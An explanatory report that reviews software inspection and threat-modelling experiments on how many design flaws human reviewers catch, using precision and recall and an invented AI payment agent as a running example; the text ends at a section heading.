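# How reliably human reviewers find design flaws in AI systems: evidence from software inspection studies

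## What is a design-level flaw, and how is inspection for one measured?

A software inspection is a planned reading of a document to find flaws in it without running the system. The readers are called inspectors, and the document can be a list of requirements, a design, a test plan or the code itself. IBM was using the method by the mid-1970s, and it is still in use today. NASA requires its project managers to perform and report peer reviews or inspections of requirements, plans, designs, code and test procedures. Inspection is also practical to measure, because an experimenter can give the same document to twenty people and count the flaws each one finds.

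Outside groups have recently begun to review frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, and much of this work, like software inspection, is reading. A review panel may get a description of how a company has connected a model to its tools, data and safeguards, and look for what could go wrong. The panel will presumably miss some flaws, and software inspection studies are the obvious place to look for a rough idea of how many. Those studies depend on a few definitions.

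### Flaws and bugs

Security engineers sort software defects into bugs and flaws. *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) defines a bug as a problem in the implementation and a flaw as the result of a mistake or oversight in the design.

A design-level flaw is a fault in the arrangement of a system's parts, permissions and data flows. For example, a bank's phone app might check the customer's daily withdrawal limit on the phone, while the bank's server pays out whatever the app requests. Every line of code may do exactly what its programmer intended, but the check runs on a device the customer controls, so anyone who can alter the app can remove the limit. The repair is to move the check to the server. By contrast, a loop that reads eleven entries from a list when it should read ten is a bug. The plan was sound, and a programmer can repair the program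 by changing the one line that departs from it.

The line between design flaws and coding errors is less clear than the examples suggest. In *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws*, Tuma, Hosseini and colleagues (2019) catalogued 19 security design flaws, including a failure to validate incoming data. By the end of the paper they proposed dropping that one, because they considered a missing check on a field to be bad programming rather than a design flaw. Arce and colleagues, by contrast, devote a section of their top ten to having an approach that validates all data. Both positions make sense, since forgetting to check one field is a coding error, while having no agreed place for checks is a design problem. Anyone counting design flaws has to decide whether to include missing validation, and that decision affects the total.

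### How an inspection runs

Formal inspection dates from 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described how IBM teams did it. *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) reduces the process to four activities that fit most later variants.

An inspection starts with planning, in which an organiser schedules the work. Each inspector then reads the document alone and writes down suspected flaws, sometimes using a reading technique (a set procedure, such as a checklist, that guides what the reader looks for). The inspectors then usually hold a collection meeting, where a moderator helps them merge their lists, discard false alarms and record the rest. Finally, the document's author corrects the flaws.

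Fagan's own rules were stricter. He wanted about four people: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, the designer, the programmer who would write the code, and a tester. One of them paraphrased the design aloud until the group had covered every piece of logic at least once. The group was to find errors, leave the solutions for later, and stop after two hours, because teams found fewer errors when they went on longer. Afterwards, the moderator checked the repairs, and if the author had reworked more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

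Fagan expected inspectors to find most flaws in the meeting, but later evidence on design inspections points the other way. He saw the reading each inspector did alone beforehand as education, though it might turn up an occasional flagrant error. In *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (1995), McCarthy, Porter and colleagues reviewed two sets of records from the telephone company AT&T. In 20 design inspections, only about 5% of the faults were first found at the meeting. In more than 100 code inspections, the average was 33%, ranging from zero in many meetings to as much as 80% in some.

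McCarthy and colleagues found no simple explanation for the gap, and they point out that such case studies lack the controls to provide one. But they asked AT&T developers how they worked, and the answers suggest a possible reason. Some developers read to find faults and used the meeting to pass them on to the author. Others read only to get familiar with the code and left the search for the meeting. A meeting made up of the second group will find more new faults. For design documents, then, individual reading appears to find nearly everything the inspection finds, provided the inspectors read to find faults.

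### A small deployment with three flaws

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a model that can take actions through software tools, pay its suppliers. A reviewer would have to examine the whole deployment architecture, which consists of the model and the tools, permissions, data stores, logs, safeguards and human approvals around it.

Engineers often draw such a system as a data-flow diagram, which shows people, programs and stores of data, with arrows for whatever passes between them. In words, the company's diagram has these arrows:

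- Clerk → model agent: an instruction, such as to pay this month's invoices.
- Model agent → tool gateway: a request to use a tool. The gateway is the program that carries out the agent's requests, and the agent has no other way to act.
- Credential store → tool gateway: the key that opens the tool. The store holds one key for each tool.
- Tool gateway → approval service → human approver: any payment of €1,000 or more. The answer comes back along the same path, and if none arrives within a minute the gateway goes ahead.
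- Tool gateway → supplier database, email or payment system: the action itself.
- Tool gateway → log: a record of each database query and each payment.

The design has three ordinary flaws. The first is that every clerk and agent uses the same payment key, so when a payment goes wrong, the payment system's records show which key was used but not who used it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency about identity for AI agents, says people commonly share their own credentials with agents. It warns that this leaves gaps in accountability, and recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions.

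The next flaw is that the gateway records queries and payments but not emails, so if the agent emails a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the log will not show it. Tuma and colleagues list this flaw in their catalogue as insufficient auditing, and MITRE's *Architectural Concepts*, part of a public list of software weaknesses, also classes weaknesses in audit components as design and architecture problems.

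If the approval service crashes, or the approver is at lunch, the one-minute rule lets large payments go through without a human decision. MITRE lists this common flaw as *CWE-636*, "failing open", in which a design responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than it needed to. Somebody at the invented company probably thought the rule was helpful, and MITRE says the typical motive is to keep things working and hold down support costs. It also notes that administrators end up with a false sense of security.

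A bug in the same system, by contrast, would be a mistake in the code. Suppose the gateway's programmer typed "more than €1,000" where the design calls for "€1,000 or more", so that a payment of exactly €1,000 skips approval. Reviewers could not find this mistake by studying the diagram, because it is only in the code.

### Precision, recall and productivity

An inspector now spends forty minutes with the diagram and reports four suspected flaws. The experimenter scores the report by counting true positives (TP), which are reported flaws that exist; false positives (FP), which are reported flaws that do not exist; and false negatives (FN), which are existing flaws the inspector did not report. Tuma and colleagues count a reported flaw as a true positive only if the inspector names the right flaw at the right location in the architecture.

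| What the inspector wrote | What the design contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts through one payment key | True | TP |
| The gateway does not log emails | True | TP |
| The agent can read the payment key | False: only the gateway receives it | FP |
| The gateway does not log payments | False: it logs payments | FP |
| Nothing about the one-minute rule | Payments go through when approval fails | FN |

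The fourth item shows how the condition about place applies. Missing log entries are a real problem in this design, but the inspector reported one in a place where no entry is missing.

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 2 / (2 + 2) = 50%

Recall is the share of existing flaws that the inspector reported:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 67%

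Productivity is the number of correct flaws per hour of work. Forty minutes is two thirds of an hour, so

productivity = TP / hours = 2 / (2/3) = 3 flaws per hour

The three figures can vary independently. An inspector who reported only the shared key, after five minutes, would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 33% and a productivity of 12 flaws per hour. The figures are also limited because they count every flaw equally. Our inspector found two of the three flaws, but the scores don't reflect that the missed one lets large payments go out with no human decision.

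Studies use different names for recall. Fagan called it error detection efficiency, Laitenberger and colleagues call it effectiveness, and McCarthy and colleagues call it the fault detection rate. Each is the number of flaws found divided by the total number present.

### Why recall needs a list

Measuring precision requires only someone competent to judge each report. The engineer who designed the gateway can assess the four items one at a time from the diagram. She may misjudge one or be defensive about her own work, but she does not need to know what other flaws the system has.

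Recall is harder to measure because inspectors don't record the flaws they miss, which are the false negatives. Counting these requires a list of all the flaws in the document, which researchers call the ground truth. In practice, the list consists of the flaws that the experimenters believe exist.

Experimenters compile the list of known flaws in various ways. Tuma and colleagues settled on 48 security design flaws in about 30 pages of documentation for a home monitoring system, and reassessed the list after their first experiment. However, the hits and misses they report for each inspector add up to 47. McCarthy and colleagues searched their two requirements documents, in which they had planted no faults, and counted 42 faults in one and 26 in the other. Experimenters can also plant flaws, so that they know exactly which ones they added, but the document may already have contained others.

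For a program at the insurer Aetna, Fagan added the errors that design and code inspections had caught, 38 per thousand statements, to the 8 per thousand that were found later. Acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no more. Inspection had therefore caught 82% of all the errors found, which was its measured efficiency. The method is sensible for errors that show up in use, but a flaw like the one-minute rule could go unnoticed for years until the approval service failed. Public records don't fill this gap, because design problems are hard to fix and so are rarely reported, according to MITRE's entry on failing open.

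An incomplete list of known flaws distorts the scores. Suppose the invented gateway could also delete log entries, and both the experimenters and our inspector missed this flaw. The true recall would be 2 out of 4, or 50%, rather than the published 67%. If the inspector had reported the flaw, the experimenters would have marked a correct finding as a false positive, and precision would have been 2 out of 5 instead of 3 out of 5. Tuma and colleagues faced a related difficulty with gaps in the documentation, so they told their inspectors to report a flaw whenever the document did not say enough to rule one out. That rule is reasonable, but a different one would have produced different scores.

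A panel that reviews a real AI deployment has no such list of flaws, because the panel exists to find them. Its members can debate whether each finding is right and so arrive at something like precision, but they cannot calculate their recall from the findings alone.

### Safety cases

AI review panels often work from a different kind of document, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into an argument, the evidence, an objective (that the system is safe enough) and a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks. A safety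 case is useful to a panel because it sets out what the developer claims and why, while a diagram only shows how the parts connect. Sometimes it is also the only document the panel can get. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers worked from a published argument without a model of the system, so they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails.

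Reviewers of a safety case look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in its argument. Only some defeaters are design-level flaws, and a safety case can easily leave out a flaw that is present in the design. For example, the invented company might claim that a human approves every payment of €1,000 or more, and support the claim with a month of records in which a human did. A panel could find the one-minute rule by reading the diagram, but with only the safety case, it would have to think to ask what happens when nobody answers.

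## How many design flaws do inspectors find, and how many of their reports are correct?

In experiments where people looked for security problems in a software design, the average share of problems they found (recall) ranged from about 30% to 60%. The share of their reports that were correct (precision) varied more, from about 40% in the worst experiment to about 93% in the best. Most of this evidence comes from four studies that used students as inspectors. A small group of researchers ran all four, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be.

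### Six inspectors and a list of questions

Tuma and colleagues tested their catalogue of 19 security design flaws on six people. The catalogue began as a master's thesis by two of the team, Hosseini and Malamas's *Design Flaws as Security Threats* (2017). They collected known weaknesses from public databases, traced each one to its cause in the design, and merged those with the same cause. They then wrote questions to help an inspector detect each flaw. After a student who tried an early version found the open questions frustrating, Hosseini and Malamas reworded them all as yes-or-no questions, with "no" pointing to a flaw. For missing authentication, for instance, the inspector asks whether every outside user or system that can reach something valuable has to pass an authentication point first.

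Three master's students and three doctoral students inspected the design, each working alone. The experimenters discarded a fourth master's student's report because the student had not taken the task seriously. The six inspectors read the 30 pages on the home monitoring system, whose sensors send smoke or temperature readings through a gateway to a cloud service, where the customer can see them. The documents covered scenarios, requirements and architecture, but contained no security requirements. The inspectors worked through all 19 entries and recorded each flaw with its location, which took about two and a half hours on average.

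| Inspector | Correct | Incorrect | Missed | Precision | Recall | Correct flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master's 1 | 23 | 2 | 24 | 92.0% | 48.9% | 9.5 |
| Master's 2 | 26 | 3 | 21 | 89.7% | 55.3% | 9.4 |
| Master's 3 | 19 | 4 | 28 | 82.6% | 40.4% | 6.0 |
| Doctoral 1 | 24 | 1 | 23 | 96.0% | 51.1% | 8.2 |
| Doctoral 2 | 20 | 1 | 27 | 95.2% | 42.6% | 8.5 |
| Doctoral 3 | 30 | 0 | 17 | 100% | 63.8% | 17.7 |

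On average, 92.6% of an inspector's reports were correct (precision), and an inspector found 50.4% of the flaws (recall). The typical inspector made about 25 reports, two of them wrong, and missed 23 flaws. The best of the six inspectors made no false reports but still missed 17 flaws.

With so few inspectors, the average could easily have come out somewhat differently. The six recalls have a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points, so the standard error of their mean is 8.6/√6, or 3.5 points. A 95% t-interval for six observations extends 2.57 standard errors in each direction:

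50.4% ± 2.57 × 3.5% ≈ 41% to 59%

This range accounts for chance in who took part, but not for how recall might differ with another system or list of flaws, because all six participants read the same documents and the experimenters scored them against the same list. The results also provide little evidence about the effect of education. The doctoral students' average recall was four percentage points higher, but that could be luck, because each group had only three people and the doctoral students' recall ranged from 43% to 64%.

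In the published version of their paper, Tuma and colleagues corrected the length of their list of flaws from 48 to 47. But they still report that the doctoral students found an average of 14.8 correct flaws per hour, while the three students' individual figures average 11.5. This error also raises the reported average for all six inspectors to 11.5, coincidentally the same as the students' correct average, when it should be about 9.9. It does not affect precision or recall.

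Gaps in the documents account for some of the misses. Six inspectors each looked for 47 flaws, which gives 282 results, each a hit or a miss. Tuma and colleagues flagged the 71 results (25%) where the inspector had complained of too little information to decide. Of these, 32 were hits and 39 were misses. In some of the flagged misses, the inspector reported the right flaw but could not say where it was. Even if all 39 had counted as found, recall would have been only 64%, so missing information cannot explain most of the misses.

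Some of that missing information was security knowledge that the participants lacked. Two of the 19 entries, sending data in an insecure way and having no process for revoking a user's access, accounted for 26 of the 39 flagged misses. To detect the insecure sending of data, the inspector had to ask whether the design prevented replay attacks, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again. The participants did not know what a replay attack was, so more documentation would not have helped them detect this flaw.

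### Ten teams using STRIDE

The other three studies measured threat analysis, which means searching a design for ways someone could attack it. A threat is a way to exploit a flaw. At the invented company with the payment agent, the one-minute rule is a flaw, and the threat is that a dishonest clerk could flood the approval service until it stops answering and then order a large payment.

STRIDE, Microsoft's threat analysis method, takes its name from six kinds of threat. For the payment agent, they might look like this:

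- Spoofing: an outsider poses as a clerk and gives the agent instructions.
- Tampering: someone changes a supplier's bank details in the database.
- Repudiation: a clerk denies ordering a payment, and the shared key cannot prove otherwise.
- Information disclosure: the agent emails bank details to a stranger.
- Denial of service: the clerk's flood of requests stops the approval service.
- Elevation of privilege: a clerk obtains the approver's rights.

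The analysts first draw a data-flow diagram. They then use a chart to look up which kinds of threat to consider for each element. For example, they consider spoofing and repudiation for a person outside the system, and all six kinds for a running program. They work through a tree of typical threats for each combination of element and kind, and write up the ones that apply.

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, gave this task to 41 master's students in ten teams. The system was a newspaper publishing platform, described in about 50 pages, and each team could analyse all or part of it. The teams started in a four-hour lab session and finished at home over about ten days, spending an average of 25 person-hours per team. Two of the researchers independently scored the 260 threats that the teams reported, and disagreed on fewer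 than 4% of them. This suggests that the scoring was reliable, but not that the list they scored against was.

Average precision was 81% and average recall was 36%. An average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. It found 1.8 correct threats per hour of searching, or 0.9 per hour including the time spent writing them up.

The average recall of 36% describes the teams poorly because their results varied so widely. One team found 53 of the 55 threats on its list, or 96%. Another found 63%, and the remaining eight found between 13% and 37%. Without the top team, the mean falls to about 29%, and the median of all ten is 26%. It is unclear why the top team did so well. It had five members and the smallest diagram, but another team of five found only 16 of 60 threats, and Scandariato and colleagues found no correlation between diagram size and the number of correct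 threats. The top team also made the most false reports, 15, although its precision of 78% was close to average.

In the third year, the researchers repeated the study with four new teams, who first added authentication and authorisation to the platform. Precision was 76% and recall 31%. These teams drew diagrams with more than three times as many elements as the earlier teams and spent nearly three times as long, an average of 74 person-hours. Productivity fell to 0.5 correct threats per hour. Four teams are too few to show that recall really dropped, and only one researcher scored them, but the result gives no reason to think the low recall of the first two years was a fluke.

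In the first two years, Scandariato and colleagues also found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it reported. Similarly, in the home monitoring experiment, the inspector with the highest recall was the fastest, at about 1.7 hours. But this is weak evidence that extra time is useless, because the teams decided how long to work, and struggling teams may well take longer. Measuring the effect of time would require experimenters to set how long teams work, and none did so here.

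The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed. They rated the steps of STRIDE as easy or of normal difficulty, and gave the researchers the same impression in conversations at their final exams. Scandariato and colleagues recognised that this evidence is indirect and recommended that a later study ask the question directly. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to have found more correct ones, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This fits the researchers' reading, since the teams that found the search easy may not have noticed how much there was to find.

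### Two versions of STRIDE

STRIDE has two versions. In the per-element version, analysts examine one element of the diagram at a time. In the per-interaction version, they examine pairs of elements and the data that passes between them. Tuma and Scandariato (2018) compared the two in a controlled experiment, published in *Two Architectural Threat Analysis Techniques Compared* and reprinted in full in Tuma (2021), *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*. They randomly assigned 110 master's students to 27 teams of about four. Each team spent a four-hour lab session on the same home monitoring system that the six inspectors later read.

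Recall was 62% for the per-element teams and 49% for the per-interaction teams. Average precision was 60% in both groups. The per-element teams were also more productive, but that difference could have been due to chance. According to the handbook that describes the two versions, they lead to the same number of threats, so the gap in recall was a surprise. The evidence for that gap is weaker than its p-value of 0.028 suggests, because Tuma and Scandariato tested three outcomes, and a standard correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017.

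They suggest that the per-interaction teams may have done worse because their diagrams were larger, with 42 elements on average against 37. Any such disadvantage did not come from having more threats to find, because the threats found and missed add up to about 23 per team in both groups.

Precision averaged 60% across teams, but the share of all reports that were correct was lower. Per-element teams made an average of 14.3 correct and 14.2 incorrect reports, so only about 50% of their combined reports were correct. For per-interaction teams, the figure was about 44%. A few teams must have produced a large share of the incorrect reports. The combined figures matter more than the team average to anyone who has to check every report, as a developer would.

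Students in this experiment also answered the direct question about missed threats. Most thought that 50–75% of their reports were correct, which was about right. They were slightly less confident that they had found every threat, but 47.7% of them estimated their recall about correctly, so "unaware" is too strong a word for the students as a group.

Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with 45 students in 22 teams, nearly all of them pairs, who had about two hours. Average precision was 40% for per-element and 43% for per-interaction. They quote the original figures as 62% and 58%, but the original paper gives 60% for both. They did not count missed threats, so they could not measure recall or retest the one significant difference in the original. They could not show either that the two versions differ in precision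 or that they are equivalent, which is unsurprising with 22 teams whose precision ranged from 0% to 87%.

The scoring explains part of the low precision. At least one team in each group listed many threat categories but left out the description, the assumption or both. Mbaka and Tuma counted all of these as wrong, whether or not the category fitted the element. They had repeatedly warned the students about such omissions, but had also told them that stating assumptions was optional. One pair handed in 70 threats, 63 of which counted as incorrect. Even without that pair, only 41% of the reported threats were correct, and two teams found no correct threats.

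The replication also shows that productivity can be misleading on its own. The fastest pair found 10 correct threats in 55 minutes, nearly 11 per hour and by far the highest rate in the experiment, but it also reported 30 incorrect ones. The slowest pair found 3 correct threats in five and a half hours.

### Why precision can be high while recall is low

Tuma and colleagues suggest that high precision and low recall may be a common trait of techniques in which people analyse an architecture by hand. The results so far give this only partial support:

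| Study | Inspectors | Precision | Recall | Correct reports per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuma and colleagues | 6 people | 93% | 50% | 9.9 per person |
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 teams | 81% | 36% | 1.8 per person |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 4 teams | 76% | 31% | 0.5 per person |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per-element | 14 teams | 60% | 62% | 4.4 per team |
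| Tuma and Scandariato, per-interaction | 13 teams | 60% | 49% | 3.3 per team |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per-element | 12 teams | 40% | Not measured | 2.5 per team |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per-interaction | 10 teams | 43% | Not measured | 3.6 per team |

(The last column mixes two units. Scandariato and colleagues counted person-hours, while the later STRIDE experiments evidently timed each team by the clock. A team of four that finds 4.4 threats in an hour finds about one per person-hour, so the later teams were no more productive than the earlier ones.)

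When precision is high and recall is low, this is partly because inspectors can choose not to report anything they are unsure of.

It is also easier to judge a suspected flaw than to think of it. Each closed question in the catalogue is about something specific in a particular place, and inspectors seem to answer correctly most of the time. They miss the flaws they never think to check for. Scandariato and colleagues looked for patterns in what their teams had missed and found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. Their impression was that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the teams. The tree for denial of service has 20 end points, and in that category the teams missed almost three threats for each one they found.

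Precision also depends on how many flaws the design has. Suppose an inspector checks 200 places in a design, notices half of the flaws, and wrongly reports 5% of the places that are sound. If 100 of the places have flaws, she makes 50 correct reports and 5 false ones, and her precision is 91%. If only 10 have flaws, she makes 5 correct reports and 9 or 10 false ones, and her precision is about 34%. Her recall is 50% in both cases, and she is equally good at telling flawed places from sound ones.

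The designs in these experiments were full of flaws. In the first two years of their study, Scandariato and colleagues told their students to assume that the publishing platform had no authentication, no authorisation, no logging and no encryption on its connections. In such a design, most of the flaws a reviewer suspects will be real. Precision fell only slightly, from 81% to 76%, when the third-year teams added some controls, but with four teams this is weak evidence. Still, it would be unwise to expect 80% or 90% precision from the same people on a mature system that others have already reviewed.

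Precision depends on how much a report has to get right. Three of the studies used the same home monitoring system, and their average precision ranged from 40% to 93%. The six inspectors with the catalogue had to name a flaw and its location. Tuma and Scandariato required the right location and category, an effect on something of value, a correct description of the attacker, and a realistic attack. In the earlier STRIDE study by Scandariato and colleagues, many of the false reports did not describe a realistic attack. The largest number of false reports concerned repudiation, where the teams often described threats too vaguely for anyone to tell whether they could happen. A vague report may still point to a real weakness, so differences in what the students had to write down probably explain some of the gap between 93% and 40%.

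### What counts as one flaw

Recall depends even more on the experimenters' choices, because they write the list of problems to be found. For the same home monitoring system, Tuma and colleagues counted 47 design flaws, while Tuma and Scandariato counted about 23 threats for an average team. Both counts are defensible because they measure different things. The threat count also varied with the diagram each team had drawn, so Tuma had to make a separate list for every team.

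The number of threats in a design depends on how they are counted. For the publishing platform, Scandariato and colleagues first listed every threat to every element in each team's diagram, an average of 214 per team. But the teams had used a shortcut that STRIDE allows, called reduction, in which analysts describe a threat such as eavesdropping once even if it affects several data flows. The researchers therefore counted each kind of threat once, which cut the list to about 60. An average team's 21 correct threats would have been about 10% of the longer list. The shorter list is fairer to what the teams set out to do, but the 36% is a share of kinds of threat and doesn't show whether a team noticed every place where a threat applied.

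Merging flaws of the same kind can reverse the ranking of two inspectors. Suppose a design has eight unencrypted connections, one shared key and one approval rule that fails open. There are ten flaws if we count by location, but three if we count by kind. An inspector who marks only the eight connections has a recall of 80% by location and 33% by kind. Another inspector, who reports one of the connections, the key and the rule, has a recall of 30% by location and 100% by kind. Most people would prefer the second inspector's review.

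Tuma and colleagues counted a flaw separately at each location, so 19 kinds of flaw became 47 flaws. Their inspectors complained that the catalogue was repetitive, and the researchers agreed. They proposed cutting it to nine entries, partly by merging pairs such as missing authorisation and missing access control, which required inspectors to look for the same information twice. A list of flaws based on those nine entries might well be shorter, but nobody has rescored the six reports against one to see what their recall would be.

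Both lists also include only problems that the inspectors had instructions to look for. Tuma and colleagues listed flaws of the 19 kinds in the catalogue their inspectors were using, and Scandariato and colleagues listed threats from the trees their students were using. The recall figures of 50% and 36% are therefore shares of those problems only. Real systems surely have problems outside the catalogue or the trees, and recall for those would presumably be lower.

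### Students as inspectors

The students knew little about security. In the comparison of the two STRIDE versions, 81% of them rated their security expertise as limited or very insufficient. Their lack of expertise affected the results. Most teams identified outsiders' attacks better than insiders' attacks, and the insider attacks they reported were very often unrealistic. A security professional would know what a replay attack is and should avoid at least some of these errors.

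In other respects the students may have had an advantage. Scandariato and colleagues gave theirs seven and a half hours of lectures, whereas most practitioners have at most two hours of training in threat modelling, according to a Microsoft report they cite. Their students also had a strong incentive to work hard, since projects made up about half of the final grade. But grades can distort the results, because students who want a high mark tend to hand in more threats, many of them wrong. Mbaka and Tuma therefore graded only participation. Their students still had the lowest precision, so grades cannot be the main cause of false reports.

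The researchers defend the use of students by citing studies in which students performed about as well as professionals. Some of those studies used tasks that are not much like finding flaws, such as selecting requirements or estimating how long a project will take. There is a little evidence from threat analysis itself. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues report in *Finding security threats that matter* that security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of results in two industrial case studies.

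## Do checklists and other reading techniques help inspectors find more?

Some reading techniques probably help, but experimental results conflict on which ones. In one experiment with practitioners, teams whose members each read a design from a different point of view found 58% of the flaws, while teams with a checklist found 43%. Experiments with students did not reproduce that advantage, and neither of two attempts to pool the published results showed that either technique was clearly better. For inspecting designs, usage-based reading, in which inspectors follow the system's most important uses, has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from only three experiments.

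### How the techniques work

An inspector without a technique reads the document however she likes and relies on her own experience, which researchers call ad hoc reading. An experienced inspector can follow a hunch, but a novice may not know where to begin. At the invented company with the payment agent, a security engineer who once investigated a payment fraud might go straight to the approval service. A new graduate might read all six arrows in the diagram and think each looks reasonable.

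In checklist-based reading, every inspector gets the same list of questions, usually with yes-or-no answers. For an experiment on software designs, Laitenberger and colleagues wrote 18 questions and paired each with a place to look. A checklist for the payment agent might include these:

- Credential store: does each person and agent have a separate key?
- Log: does the gateway record every kind of action it can carry out?
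- Safeguards: if a safeguard fails, does the gateway refuse the action?

These questions would expose all three flaws in the design, but only because whoever wrote them already knew the flaws. Real checklists usually come from records of past flaws, or from the literature if an organisation has no records, so inspectors may miss kinds of flaw that nobody has written down. A generic security checklist would probably cover shared keys and missing log entries, but it might well leave out what happens when the approver is away.

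Laitenberger and colleagues also point out that checklists rarely explain how to answer their questions. An inspector could glance at the arrow from the gateway to the log and tick "yes". To answer properly, she would have to list everything the gateway can do (query the database, send emails, make payments) and compare that with what it records. Nobody can tell afterwards which she did, because a checklist doesn't require her to write down her analysis.

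In defect-based reading, each inspector gets instructions and questions for one type of flaw, such as missing functions or inconsistent data. Researchers developed it for requirements documents. Three of five experiments on these documents found that it beat checklists or ad hoc reading. A pooled analysis of all five favoured it, but the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

Perspective-based reading divides the work by role. Each inspector gets a short introduction to what someone in their role cares about, step-by-step instructions for producing something that person would need, and a few questions to answer along the way. The idea is that people understand a document better when they have to use it. In the experiment by Laitenberger and colleagues, inspectors in the designer's role compared the design with earlier analysis documents and marked each part once they had checked it. Testers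 made up test cases and traced them through the design, and implementers checked whether they had enough information to write the code.

For the payment agent, the roles could be a tester and an auditor. The tester writes three cases for a €5,000 payment, in which the approver accepts, refuses or doesn't answer. For each case, she writes down what the gateway should do and then traces what it would do. She finds the one-minute rule when she traces the case where the approver doesn't answer. The auditor picks one action of each kind and tries to work out from the records who ordered it. He can't tell who ordered the email, because the gateway kept no record, or who ordered the payment, because everyone uses the same key.

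Whoever wrote these roles also knew the flaws, so a fairer test is to use questions that other people wrote for other systems. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a set of security questions that it dates to 2002. In the tester's role, the inspector checks whether the system enters a secure state, or starts a plausible recovery, after a failure. That question leads directly to the one-minute rule. In the designer's role, she checks whether administrators have separate accounts with limited access or share one all-powerful account, which is close to the problem with the payment key. In the attacker's role, she invents ways to exploit the system. None of the published questions is about logging, so inspectors in all three roles might overlook the missing email records.

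In usage-based reading, someone first lists what people do with the system and ranks these use cases by their importance to users. The inspector follows the top use case through the design, then moves on to the next. At the invented company, the list might start with paying a large invoice and end with answering a supplier's question by email. To follow the large payment, the inspector traces the clerk's instruction, the request for approval and the payment itself, which takes her past both the shared key and the one-minute rule. The unlogged emails come last, so she may run out of time before she reaches them.

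This order makes sense if flaws in the top use cases would do the most damage. That is doubtful for security, because use cases describe what honest users want to do and so would not include, for example, emailing bank details to a stranger.

With any of these techniques, someone has to decide which pages each inspector reads. *Using Inspection Technology in Object-oriented Development Projects* (Laitenberger, Atkison and El Emam, 2000) recommends dividing a large set of documents by component instead of by document type. One inspection would then cover everything about the tool gateway, including its part of the diagram, its permissions and its approval rules. This seems sensible, since a policy that requires human approval and a setting that skips it after a minute may be in different files. However, the paper's experiment compared reading techniques and did not test this way of dividing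 documents.

### Perspectives against checklists

Laitenberger and colleagues compared perspectives with checklists in a training course for 18 practitioners. Most had worked as programmers, with a median of two years' programming experience, and none had taken part in an inspection before. They read two designs in UML, a standard notation for drawing software. The design for an online quiz had 21 known flaws in 21 pages, and the design for a shop's sales system had 19 in 18 pages. Most of the flaws made the designs incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent rather than insecure.

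Everyone used both techniques, one on each design, and drew lots to decide which came first. The researchers grouped them into six teams of three and counted a flaw as found if any member had reported it before the team met. On average, teams found 58% of the flaws with perspectives and 43% with checklists.

With so few teams, the difference of 15 percentage points is uncertain. Laitenberger and colleagues report a t-value of 3.17, which implies a standard error of 15/3.17, or about 4.7 points. With six teams, as with the six inspectors who used the catalogue, the 95% interval is

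15 ± 2.57 × 4.7 ≈ 3 to 27 percentage points

The real advantage could therefore be slight or very large. The researchers report a 41% improvement, the average of the six teams' relative gains. The ratio of the two average recalls gives a 35% improvement.

The difference in time per flaw was clearer. Perspective teams spent an average of 56 person-minutes on each flaw they found, and checklist teams spent 132. The gap appeared both in individual reading (43 minutes against 85) and in the meetings (13 against 47). The difference had a p-value of 1/64, or 0.0156, the lowest that an exact test on six pairs of results can give. Checklist readers also spent longer reading, perhaps because each had to check the whole design. Laitenberger and colleagues had expected perspective readers to take at least as long, because they had more to do.

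The comparison may have been unfair to checklists. The researchers could not find an existing checklist for this kind of design, so they wrote their own, and a poor one would have made the perspectives look better than they were. Two of the researchers had also developed the method for adapting perspectives to such designs. The researchers could confirm from the perspective readers' notes that they had followed the instructions, but could not confirm this for the checklist readers, who left only ticks in boxes.

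Perspectives also did better in a larger study with professionals, but that study concerned program code. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) describes how 60 developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany inspected code modules in pairs, in three runs of 20 people. When a pair used perspectives, one member read as a tester, while the other worked out what each function did and compared that with the specification.

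The pairs found between 58% and 78% of the flaws on average, depending on the run and the technique. Perspective pairs did better in every run, by roughly 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, going by the effect sizes in the paper. The difference was statistically significant in two of the three runs. The researchers combined the runs into a single p-value of 0.000016, which is too low because they seem to have used two degrees of freedom where their formula requires six. The correct value is about 0.001, so their conclusion still holds.

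The Bosch study is good evidence that perspectives can help professionals. But its checklist readers were looking for bugs, such as variables that have no value yet, rather than design flaws, so it provides little evidence about reading an architecture diagram.

### Students at Osaka

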